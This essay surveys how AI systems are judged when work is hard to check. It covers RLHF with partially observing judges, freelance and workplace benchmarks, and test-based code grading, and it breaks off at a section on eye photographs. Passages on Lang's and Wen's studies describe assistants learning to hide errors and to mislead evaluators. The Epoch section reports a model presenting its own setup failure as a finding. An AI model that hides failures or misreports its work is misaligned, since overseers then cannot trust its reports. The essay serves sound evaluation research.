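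Planted errors also test only whether a judge can tell a report from a damaged copy of it, not whether the judge can choose between two reports that take different approaches.

### Scoring questions that have no right answer

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied methods for getting correct answers from a model without human labels for the task. They included questions without a right answer in their tests, and argued that earlier results may be too optimistic because the test datasets contained only items with a well-defined answer.

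They mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political statements about what ought to happen. Each method scored every item on how likely it was to be true. A good method should score correct solutions very high, incorrect solutions very low, and political statements somewhere in between. None of the methods they tried did this reliably.

This scoring still relies on known answers for the mathematics and on the researchers' decision that the political statements have none. It tests whether a method can, in effect, say it can't tell, which matters because people need to know when to ignore its verdicts. It doesn't test whether a method can pick the better of two political essays.

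Somebody has to decide what "better" means. In a small demonstration in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the researchers pretended to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun. They asked a model which of two poems was better without telling it about this preference, and their method did no better than guessing.

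## When hard-to-judge work is kept and judged anyway

Researchers who can't find people able to judge a task can still keep it, ask people to judge it as best they can, and train on those judgments. Some of the labels will then be wrong, and the reward model will learn from them in the same way as from the correct ones.

The harm from keeping hard-to-judge work depends largely on whether judges' mistakes follow a pattern. Random guesses average out with more data, but judges who favour whatever looks finished teach the system to make its work look finished. Ghafouri and colleagues give a reason to expect patterns: people without a real opinion often form one on the spot from cues in the context.

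### A judge who sees part of what happened

In "When Your AIs Deceive You", Lang and colleagues use a five-step model to work out what RLHF does when the judge sees only part of what happens.

1. The AI system sees the full state of its surroundings and acts. The resulting course of events has a true value, G.
2. The judge sees only an observation of it, such as a log file. Different courses of events can produce the same log.
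3. The judge forms a belief about what probably happened and averages the values of the possibilities.
4. The judge compares two logs by these averages. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance of each choice.
5. Standard RLHF treats the choices as if the judge had seen everything. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns how good each course of events looks, and training maximises that instead of G.

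The judge in this model knows what they want and weighs the possibilities consistently. Lang and colleagues call this an optimistic assumption and expect real judges to cause problems at least as bad as those in the model.

### The missing error message

In the paper's main example, an assistant installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs them. The drivers alone are worth 1, and both together are worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4. If the assistant also suppressed the error message, the total is −5, because the user dislikes hidden errors.

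A successful installation appears in the log either way. After a hidden failure, the log mentions only the drivers, as if the assistant had stopped there. If a judge reading such a log thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely, the judge would value the log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the assistant's options compare as follows.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True average value | How good it looks |
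|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

Training teaches the assistant to hide errors because a log with no message looks better to the judge than a log with an error in it. This happens even though the judge dislikes hidden errors and half the time suspects one. Hiding errors stops helping the assistant only when the judge's suspicion rises above 5/6, or about 83%.

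But such a suspicious judge causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA would install successfully only 10% of the time, and the judge's suspicion is 90%. The assistant should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the judge would value stopping at −4.4. Trying CUDA with honest logging is worth −2.5, and the judge would value it at −2.5 too. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because it shows that the assistant isn't hiding anything.

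### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define both failures by comparing the trained behaviour with the best possible behaviour. They use one average for how far the judge overestimates the value of what happened and another for how far the judge underestimates it.

- Deceptive inflation: the judge overestimates more than under the best behaviour, and the trained behaviour looks better. Hiding errors raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent value from 3.5 to 4.5.
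- Overjustification: the judge underestimates less than under the best behaviour, but the trained behaviour is truly worse. With the suspicious judge, the average underestimate falls from 5.4 to 0, while the true value falls from 1 to −2.5.

Overjustification can look like good communication. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

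Their theorem covers cases where the behaviour that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best. The trained behaviour must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short:

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

The trained behaviour looks better than the best behaviour but is worth less, so the left side is larger for the trained behaviour. The right side can be larger only if the overestimate is larger or the underestimate is smaller.

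The theorem gives no upper or lower bound on the loss. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, that judges choose as in the model, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the behaviour with the highest apparent value. It also assumes that the judge doesn't know how the system tends to behave. An ideal reasoner who knew the system's exact habits would estimate its average value correctly even from an empty log, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

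### Correcting for the judge's view

If researchers know what the judge saw and believed, they can fit the reward model to those beliefs instead of assuming that the judge saw everything. This sometimes solves the problem completely.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so the judge's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. If the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely, the choices fit the true values, which are 11 for both, but they also fit values of 1 for a normal success and 21 for a success with error messages switched off. No number of comparisons could rule out the second pair, and a system trained on it would switch off error messages.

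In the paper's other example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a package for numerical work. A log that mentions only Python can mean that the assistant stopped there or that NumPy installed without being logged. The judge's comparisons of other logs determine the value of stopping, and the average then determines the value of the unlogged installation.

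In general, some ambiguity remains if someone could change the values of individual states without changing how good any log looks to the judge, apart from adding the same constant to every total. That ambiguity may or may not be dangerous.

Lang and colleagues simulated four small cases in which standard RLHF learned the wrong behaviour. The corrected version learned the right behaviour in three of them, though they attributed one of these successes to luck because ambiguity remained. They also proved that small errors in modelling the judge's beliefs do little harm when there is no ambiguity.

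Outside such examples, researchers have to find out what judges believe, but people don't hold a probability for every possible state of a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a follow-up, offers a guarantee that holds only if the researchers' model of the judge covers the judge's true beliefs. Ordinary RLHF fails this condition when it treats a judge with a partial view as if they had seen everything.

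### People with three or ten minutes

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies Lang's model to evaluators who lack the time or capacity to assess everything an AI agent did. Wen and colleagues had already tested people under time limits in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF".

Wen and colleagues used two tasks, answering questions about long passages and solving programming problems. They sampled 250 questions for each task and compared outputs from before and after RLHF without telling evaluators which was which. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write test cases and run the code.

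The researchers didn't use the evaluators' own verdicts for training. For the passages, they trained one reward model on general chatbot preferences and another on people's judgments of answers to this kind of question. For programming, a program rewarded code that passed the problem's two simplest tests. This was a reasonable imitation of the evaluators' checking, because in a pilot study they wrote only 2.4 tests on average, all simple.

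| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

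The evaluators made an effort. They used the full three minutes on the passages, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds) than on those written before it (540 seconds). But the programs written after RLHF were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, such a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its mistake was easy to spot.

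Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Those models did become more accurate, and the share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect.

The payment scheme for programming discouraged "unsure" answers, which may have inflated the number of false approvals. A wrong verdict given with 75% confidence paid as much as "unsure", so an evaluator with no idea could guess at no risk. "Unsure" counted as not approving, and the extra false approvals after RLHF came mainly at 75% confidence. Some of these might have been "unsure" under a different scheme. But the payments were the same before RLHF, so they don't explain the rise on their own.

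### The missing story

The main challenge to these results concerns the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model for the passage task had access to the passage. The model being trained got only the opening of the passage, cut so short that in 86% to 88% of cases it didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, so training could only make its answers sound more convincing.

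They reran the experiment with the general reward model. The original set-up gave a similar result, with the reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

When the researchers cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. So the full story accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, but the newer model or the new prompts had already removed the original failure. The researchers didn't separate the effects of the model and the prompts, repeat the human study or rerun the version with the specific reward model. For programming, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut off, but they didn't repeat the training.

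According to Chandna and colleagues, the original authors replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design, since human evaluators realistically have limited information. That is a fair reason to use a weak judge, but not to cut the story for the model being judged. In Lang's model, only the system sees everything. In the passage experiment, neither the system nor the reward model had enough information, so the experiment is poor evidence about a capable system with a weak judge. It is still good evidence that people given three minutes will approve wrong answers if the arguments are convincing enough.

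Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF raised satisfaction, with over 80% of replies getting the top rating afterwards. In its shopping test, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading use of true statements became more common.

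### Leaving the reward model to guess

Excluding hard-to-judge cases avoids these false labels, but the reward model still has to score such cases if they come up in training. In the CUDA example, suppose the judge skips every log that doesn't mention CUDA. The remaining comparisons correctly teach the reward model that a success is worth 11 and a visible failure −4. Training then favors honest logging only if the reward model happens to score a hidden failure below −4.

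If the reward model reads the full record of commands, it may score a hidden failure much like a visible one, so hiding would gain little or nothing. If it reads only the log, which shows no error, it might give a score of 3. Hiding would then seem worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 3 = 7, more than the 4.5 it seemed worth when the judge guessed. In that case, leaving the logs out does more harm than labelling them badly.

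*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how good such guesses are, and is the best evidence for leaving hard items out. The researchers trained models on easy questions, such as high-school science, and tested them on hard ones, such as college science. Their measure resembles the share of the gap recovered in Burns's weak-to-strong experiments, but here 0% means doing no better on hard questions than an untrained model, and 100% means matching a model trained on them. On four datasets the share was usually between 70% and 100%. Easy data sometimes did better than hard data when the hard labels contained more errors or cost more to collect.

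Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They sorted the questions in six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the distance between levels grew, and sometimes the model did worse than with no training.

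The two studies measured difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues used the results of thousands of language models, and found that questions that are hard for models often aren't the ones people consider hard. Hase and colleagues relied mainly on human measures, such as school grade, which are closer to the reasons researchers exclude tasks. But they saw signs that performance may drop when the gap is large.

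Both studies trained models to answer questions, whereas a reward model has to judge answers. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) studied both kinds of model. According to Kordi and colleagues, it found that models trained to answer easy questions don't necessarily do well on harder ones, but reward models can. All of these hard questions had known answers, so none of the studies shows how a reward model does on work that nobody can judge.

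Excluding a task is therefore better when similar tasks remain in the data and the judges' mistakes follow a pattern, while keeping it makes more sense when nothing similar remains and the mistakes are mostly random. A pilot study can mislead a team because judges' error rates can change during training. Wen's evaluators approved about 30 of every 100 wrong programs before RLHF and 48 afterwards.

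A team can also leave a task out of reinforcement learning altogether, so that the system is never trained on the reward model's uncertain estimates. Removing only part of a task can leave the system with no incentive to do that part. Without the torque penalty, for example, the 2017 robots got no reward for saving effort.

### Giving judges more to work with

Often it is best to improve the record that judges see, so that fewer tasks need to be excluded or mislabelled. If the CUDA log recorded every error, including suppressed ones, the judge would rate a hidden failure at −5, and honest logging would outscore suppressing errors by 3.5 to 3.0. The assistant must not be able to edit this record.

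A fuller record takes longer to read. In the NumPy example, a successful installation adds 5, a failed one subtracts 1, and reading a long success message subtracts 1. If the installation works half the time, the short log is worth 2.0 on average and the long one 1.5. A judge who distrusts short logs will push training towards the long one, which is overjustification. The loss of 0.5 may be acceptable if the alternative is an assistant that hides its failures.

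Giving people more time for each judgment also means collecting fewer judgments. In a hundred hours, they can judge 600 programs for ten minutes each, or 100 programs for an hour each. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few judgments based on the full record with many based on only part of it. The full-record judgments could also help show whether the others are wrong in a consistent direction, which a team needs to know before it decides to keep them.

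Tools help less if the system can learn to get past them. Wen's evaluators could run every program but still approved nearly half of the wrong ones the model wrote after RLHF. A second AI system can point out flaws, as in debate, and experts can spot mistakes that students miss, but both add cost. Lang and colleagues would also like judges to be able to question the system about what they can't see, but getting truthful answers from it is an unsolved problem.

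Logs and experts cannot show a judge what hasn't happened yet. Liang and colleagues point out that Lang's model covers only what the user gains during the interaction, not what happens when the user later acts on the advice. Their remedy is to collect feedback after a simulated outcome. This also gives the judge more information, but the feedback is only as good as the simulation.

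## Paid work and software chosen because it can be graded

People also judge finished AI systems to find out what work they can do. Since 2025, several teams have given AI agents real or realistic paid jobs and had people grade the results. These tests have to leave out jobs that nobody can grade at a reasonable cost, so the published percentages don't cover those jobs.

### The Remote Labor Index

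In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects such as animated advertisements, floor plans and web games. The team came mainly from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. Each project consists of a brief, any input files and a professional's finished work. The agent gets the brief and the files. People judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The team's "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

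Unlike most of the studies discussed so far, the study by Mazeika and colleagues started from a written list, the 64 categories that Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, uses to sort its work. They removed some categories, hired freelancers from the others to supply past work, and checked each project. They ended up with 240 projects in 23 categories. Their paper's nine criteria for choosing categories fall into six groups by reason.

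| Reason | What the team left out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judging | Results that take time to appear; files that a web-based viewer can't show | Search-engine optimisation; desktop applications |
| Other people and live systems | Contact with clients, teamwork, testing a client's live services | Tutoring; project management |
| Length of contract | Open-ended, long-term roles | Long-term contracting |
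| Physical work | Anything a freelancer can't do remotely | Local photography |
| Privacy and permission | Most legal work; collecting data from sites that forbid bots | Immigration law |
| AI can already do it | Content writing and related categories | Content writing |

The paper lists 18 excluded categories but doesn't match them to criteria, so readers have to guess the reasons from the names. About four were probably excluded because the work is hard to judge: two kinds of marketing, whose results take time, and desktop and mobile development, which the viewer can't run. Six others mostly involve dealing with clients or colleagues. The remaining eight are three kinds of writing, two kinds of law, photography, performing arts and software testing.

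Removing 18 categories from 64 leaves 46, but the main text gives the number of eligible categories as 43 and the appendix gives it as 45. The appendix mentions dropping "most" legal categories but lists only two of the four. The list may be missing a third, which would explain 45 but not 43.

A larger loss comes later, as about half of the eligible categories have no project in the final set. Accounting, civil engineering and information security, for instance, are neither on the list of exclusions nor among the final categories. Perhaps freelancers offered no suitable samples, or the samples failed a later check. The paper gives no reasons by category, so these gaps are harder to interpret than the 18 named exclusions.

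The project counts have a similar gap. The team collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers and kept 207 of them. It added 7 from further categories and custom commissions, and 33 from work it found online. These add up to 247, but the reported total is 240, possibly because a final check removed seven more. The team dropped over 60% of the original 550. Mazeika and colleagues list the reasons, including incomplete briefs, a need for human contact and files that the viewer couldn't show, but not how many projects they removed for each.

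The researchers kept some projects in the test by converting unsupported files to formats the viewer could open, and often by extending the viewer to handle new file types. This takes more work than deleting a project.

### Which way the exclusions push the score

When the paper came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that most economically valuable remote work was still far beyond AI agents.

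Leaving out writing pushes this figure down. Suppose, for illustration, that writing made up a fifth of freelance work and that AI did 60% of it acceptably, but only 2.5% of everything else. The rate for all the work would be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 14%. One category can change the overall rate this much when the rate elsewhere is close to zero. The team excluded writing because it thought projects AI can already do would not provide much information. This makes sense for tracking progress on hard work, but less sense for estimating how much of all remote work AI can do.

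Leaving out teamwork and contact with clients probably raises the figure, since the agents had trouble even with projects that came with complete instructions. Mazeika and colleagues warn that an AI scoring 100% might still do worse than people on the excluded kinds of work.

In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026), the Center for AI Safety found that newer models' success rate didn't fall on projects that had taken professionals longer. The models finished some jobs in a few minutes that would take a person hours, but they still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. All of these projects were self-contained, so the finding may not extend to a role that changes from month to month.

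Excluding tasks because they are hard to judge didn't obviously raise or lower the score either. Desktop and mobile applications consist largely of code, which AI writes well, so including them might have raised the score. There is little evidence of how well AI does search-engine optimisation, because a judge would have to wait to see whether a website's ranking improved.

The paper describes the final set as highly representative of remote knowledge work. Its evidence includes a chart comparing the kinds of work in the index with those on Upwork. But the Upwork bar comes from classifying the names of categories, not actual jobs, and according to the appendix, the jobs lean more towards software than the category names do. The index therefore probably has a smaller share of software work than Upwork. The comparison of working times is better, since it uses 275 completed jobs from a random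 sample of 60 freelancers.

### Twenty minutes and a file viewer

Judges had up to 20 minutes to compare an agent's work with the professional's, and took 11.4 minutes on average. Three judges decided each project by majority vote. The team first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. It switched to an overall verdict with a written justification, which meant design work could still be judged.

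Judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when almost every project fails. Two people who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²).

The team's audits are better evidence. The team rechecked every project that judges had passed. Two of the authors also re-examined agents' work on 50 random projects and found no case where judges had wrongly rejected it. If the true rate of wrong rejections were 5.8%, a sample of 50 would contain none about one time in twenty (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the audit only rules out rates above that. Since 5.8% is more than double the automation rate of 2.5%, judges could have missed more successes than they found. Still, many failures were clear. One video was 8 seconds long instead of 8 minutes. Of the agents' deliverables, 17.6% had corrupted files or similar problems, and 35.7% were incomplete.

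Such glaring errors also made the judging quick, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall and judging times to rise as AI improved. When judges compared two agents' work instead of comparing an agent's work with a professional's, they agreed only 56.9% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had guessed among the three possible answers. Whether people can judge a project therefore also depends on how good the agent's work is, since a judge who needs eleven minutes to reject a broken floor plan may need hours to find a wrong dimension in a good one.

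The Center for AI Safety describes a bathroom redesign in which GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room made with an image generator. The picture should have come from a 3D model, but that model was malformed. A judge who looked only at the picture would have missed the problem.

An AI judge makes mistakes of this kind more often. The Center built one that could open files in professional applications, and set its threshold so that its pass rate on earlier models matched the human judges' rate of about 3.3%. On newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but because its pass rates were far too high, the Center kept human judges for the automation rate, even though they make the test slow and expensive.

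### From 2.5% to 21.25%

The top score has risen quickly. In the Center's July 2026 update, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. On the current leaderboard from Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 21.25% (51 projects), followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.83% (50 projects) and Claude Fable 5.1 with 17.92%.

Some of this rise comes from a more generous set-up. In 2025, agents could spend up to $30 on a project, and the computer-use agents had an hour by default. By July 2026, the Center gave agents up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when a task needed one, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. These changes show more fairly what the models can do, but they make it hard to tell how much the models themselves improved.

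Fable 5's score also shows that missing results can be easy to account for when someone counts them. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, when Fable 5 had a success rate of 16.1%, which corresponds to 35 successes. If it had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 35/240 = 14.6%, and if it had passed them all, 57/240 = 23.8%. The Center noted that even the lower figure beat every other model at the time, and that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. The later figure of 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes, including three among the missing 22.

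Such a range can't be calculated for the categories left out of the index, because nobody knows how much work they represent or has run an agent on that work. The benchmark's web page, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists the main exclusions among its limitations, but people who read only the ranking see a percentage with no mention of those exclusions.

### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) reported a very different figure in *GDPval*, published weeks before the Remote Labor Index. The OpenAI team chose its tasks from the top down.

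1. It took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output.
2. Within each sector, it took the occupations with the highest total pay among those that are mostly digital. An AI model labelled each of an occupation's tasks as digital or not. The occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by their relevance, importance and frequency.
3. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, and an expert needs about seven hours for each on average.

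An occupation can therefore qualify even if up to 40% of its work isn't digital, and GDPval doesn't test that part. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that need private personal data, proprietary software, a lot of unwritten know-how, or communication between people. Upwork's freelancers had done most of their projects before anyone asked whether a judge could grade them. GDPval's experts instead wrote their tasks for the test, so there is no record of work they didn't think to write up.

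The written instructions also remove part of the work, because they give the model all the context it needs, whereas people on the job often have to find out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this and report that models did worse in an experiment that gave them less context.

GDPval's judges had more time than the freelance index's. For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, taking over an hour on average for each comparison. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, well below the freelance index's 94.4%. This doesn't mean they were worse judges, because the AI's work in GDPval was much closer in quality to the human work. The judging wasn't always blind, since some models had a recognisable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

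On one test, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert's work 47.6% of the time. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were evaluated on both tests, and none of them scored above 2.1% on the freelance projects. A newspaper could therefore have cited a careful study in the same month to report either that AI was close to matching professionals or that it could do almost none of their work.

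Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of tasks. GDPval contains many reports, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index contains mostly other work, such as video, 3D modelling and design, and left out whole categories of writing because AI already did them well. The standards also differ. An agent's work passes the Remote Labor Index only if a client would accept it, while GDPval's judges ranked pieces of work against each other.

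Current performance on GDPval is harder to give as a single percentage. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat experts in 70.9% of comparisons. More recent models often appear on a variant, GDPval-AA, which rates models in Elo points. In version 2, Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861 at its release, over 100 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. These points only compare models with each other, so the 1,861 can't replace the 47.6%.

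Critics disagree about what is wrong with the choice of tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect models that score higher on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to be more useful in practice. But they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from eleven fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and biology. They deliberately left out government and real estate. This selection is reasonable for comparing expensive models, as long as nobody reads the scores as the share of all work that AI can do.

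### Tasks that a program can check

Hiring experts for an hour per comparison is too slow for training, which can involve millions of attempts. Developers therefore rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program does the grading. In outline, it works like this:

1. Developers collect problems that come with a checker, such as a known answer to compare against or a set of software tests.
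2. The model makes several attempts at each problem.
3. The checker gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
4. Training makes the more successful attempts more likely and the less successful ones less likely.

A common version compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failure as 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every attempt equals the average and counts as 0, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Problems that are far too hard or too easy therefore have no effect on training, even if developers don't remove them. Developers can still count these problems, and a hard one can become useful once the model has improved.

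A task is now usable only if a program can check it, and such tasks only partly overlap with the ones that people can judge. A program can instantly confirm the factors of a number with hundreds of digits, which nobody could do by eye. Most people can tell whether a joke is funny, but there is no simple test for it. A plan for reorganising a hospital is hard for both people and programs to judge. Checkable rewards therefore let developers train on some work that people can't judge, but exclude some work that people judge easily.

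A checker also covers only part of the work, like a judge who sees a two-second clip. Software tests show whether the program gives the right output in the cases somebody wrote down, but not whether another programmer could understand the code or whether it would fail in a case nobody thought of.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used software benchmark, includes only tasks that can be graded by running tests. It started with about 90,000 changes that programmers had proposed to 12 popular Python projects. It kept a change only if the project had accepted it, it fixed a reported issue, and it also changed the project's tests. At least one test then had to fail before the change and pass after it. This left 2,294 tasks.

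The last rule makes automatic grading possible, but it also excludes whole kinds of work. Refactoring reorganises code without changing what it does, so a pure refactoring normally doesn't make a failing test pass. Documentation changes are excluded for the same reason. These changes may be good and necessary, but the tests don't distinguish good ones from bad ones.

Not all the tasks that met these rules were gradable. In 2024, OpenAI had software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for *SWE-bench Verified*. The screening removed 68.3% of them because of vague descriptions, tests that could reject correct solutions, or other serious problems. The final set has 500 tasks. OpenAI reported how many tasks were excluded and why, which is more than most of the human-feedback datasets provide.

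Scores on software tests of this kind have since risen close to the maximum. On Scale Labs' leaderboards, Claude Fable 5.1 gets 99.1% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a later benchmark of the same type, but 67.0% on writing tests, 56.7% on refactoring and 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index. These benchmarks differ in how easy the work is to check, but also in difficulty, subject and how they count a success, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of checking.

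### The same code, graded twice

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, made a more direct comparison by grading the same code both ways. In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), it gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the project maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's reviewers then judged the code as a maintainer would and found none that a project could have accepted without changes. Code that worked still had problems such as too few tests of its own, missing documentation or poor formatting.

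The 38% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points because it comes from only 18 tasks. A score of zero also makes the code sound less useful than it was. METR estimated that code that passed the tests needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would take for the whole task. A programmer might be glad to have such a draft, but the tests would count it as finished when a reviewer would still send it back.

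A follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used more code and better-placed judges. METR asked four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project, and decide whether they would accept them.

To check how strict the maintainers were, METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR scaled the AI results accordingly, so an approval rate of 34% would count as 34/68 = 50%. Otherwise, some of the maintainers' ordinary strictness or inconsistency would have looked like a weakness of the AI. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, and their scores for the models were about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic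 scores.

The agents could not revise their code after a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer normally would, so the gap doesn't show what they could have achieved with feedback. They also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer models may have a smaller gap. The study does show that code can pass the tests without satisfying a maintainer, and a model whose training reward comes only from tests gets full reward for such code.

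METR could measure this gap only because every task came with tests. A refactoring or a piece of documentation would have no automatic score to compare with the maintainer's verdict. The estimate of one half therefore measures how much tests miss, but only for work selected for having tests.

### Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own office. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had models do jobs such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Their colleagues Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the test covered six models and 11 tasks. The sample is tiny and not representative of the economy, but the judges knew exactly what each piece of work was for.

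The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected their work or sent it back for revision on every task. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment or picking up a style from examples.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked only whether the experiment had run and the report was complete would have passed this work. Someone had to understand the experiment to see that its setup had caused the failures.

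Hong and colleagues also removed a task because AI had become good at it. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. As with the writing projects in the Remote Labor Index, the exclusion lowers the average. If the chart task had stayed in as a twelfth, equally weighted task with a score of 100%, an average of 65% would have risen to about 68%. The team reports the removal as a result in itself, so readers can take it into account.

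A second round in November 2026 used newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so grading by hand revealed a difference that the index did not. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to use them as graders.

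Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Epoch's results fit that description, and so does the way developers train models, since they can reward every attempt at a checkable task but usually can't do so for an open-ended one. Researchers know much less about the open-ended side, where their evidence comes from a few hundred freelance projects, 220 publicly released GDPval tasks and Epoch's 11 office jobs, all of which somebody had to be able to grade. If work such as managing a project or advising a client over several months is harder still for AI, the gap is wider than these tests can measure.

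## Eye photographs that doctors could not grade

Researchers seldom find out what happens when a system is given the kind of item they left out of its test, but in one medical case they did. A team at Google tested a program that reads photographs of the eye, and left out the images that specialists couldn't grade. Clinics in Thailand and India then used the program on patients whose photographs were often no better than the ones left out.

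### Reading a retina

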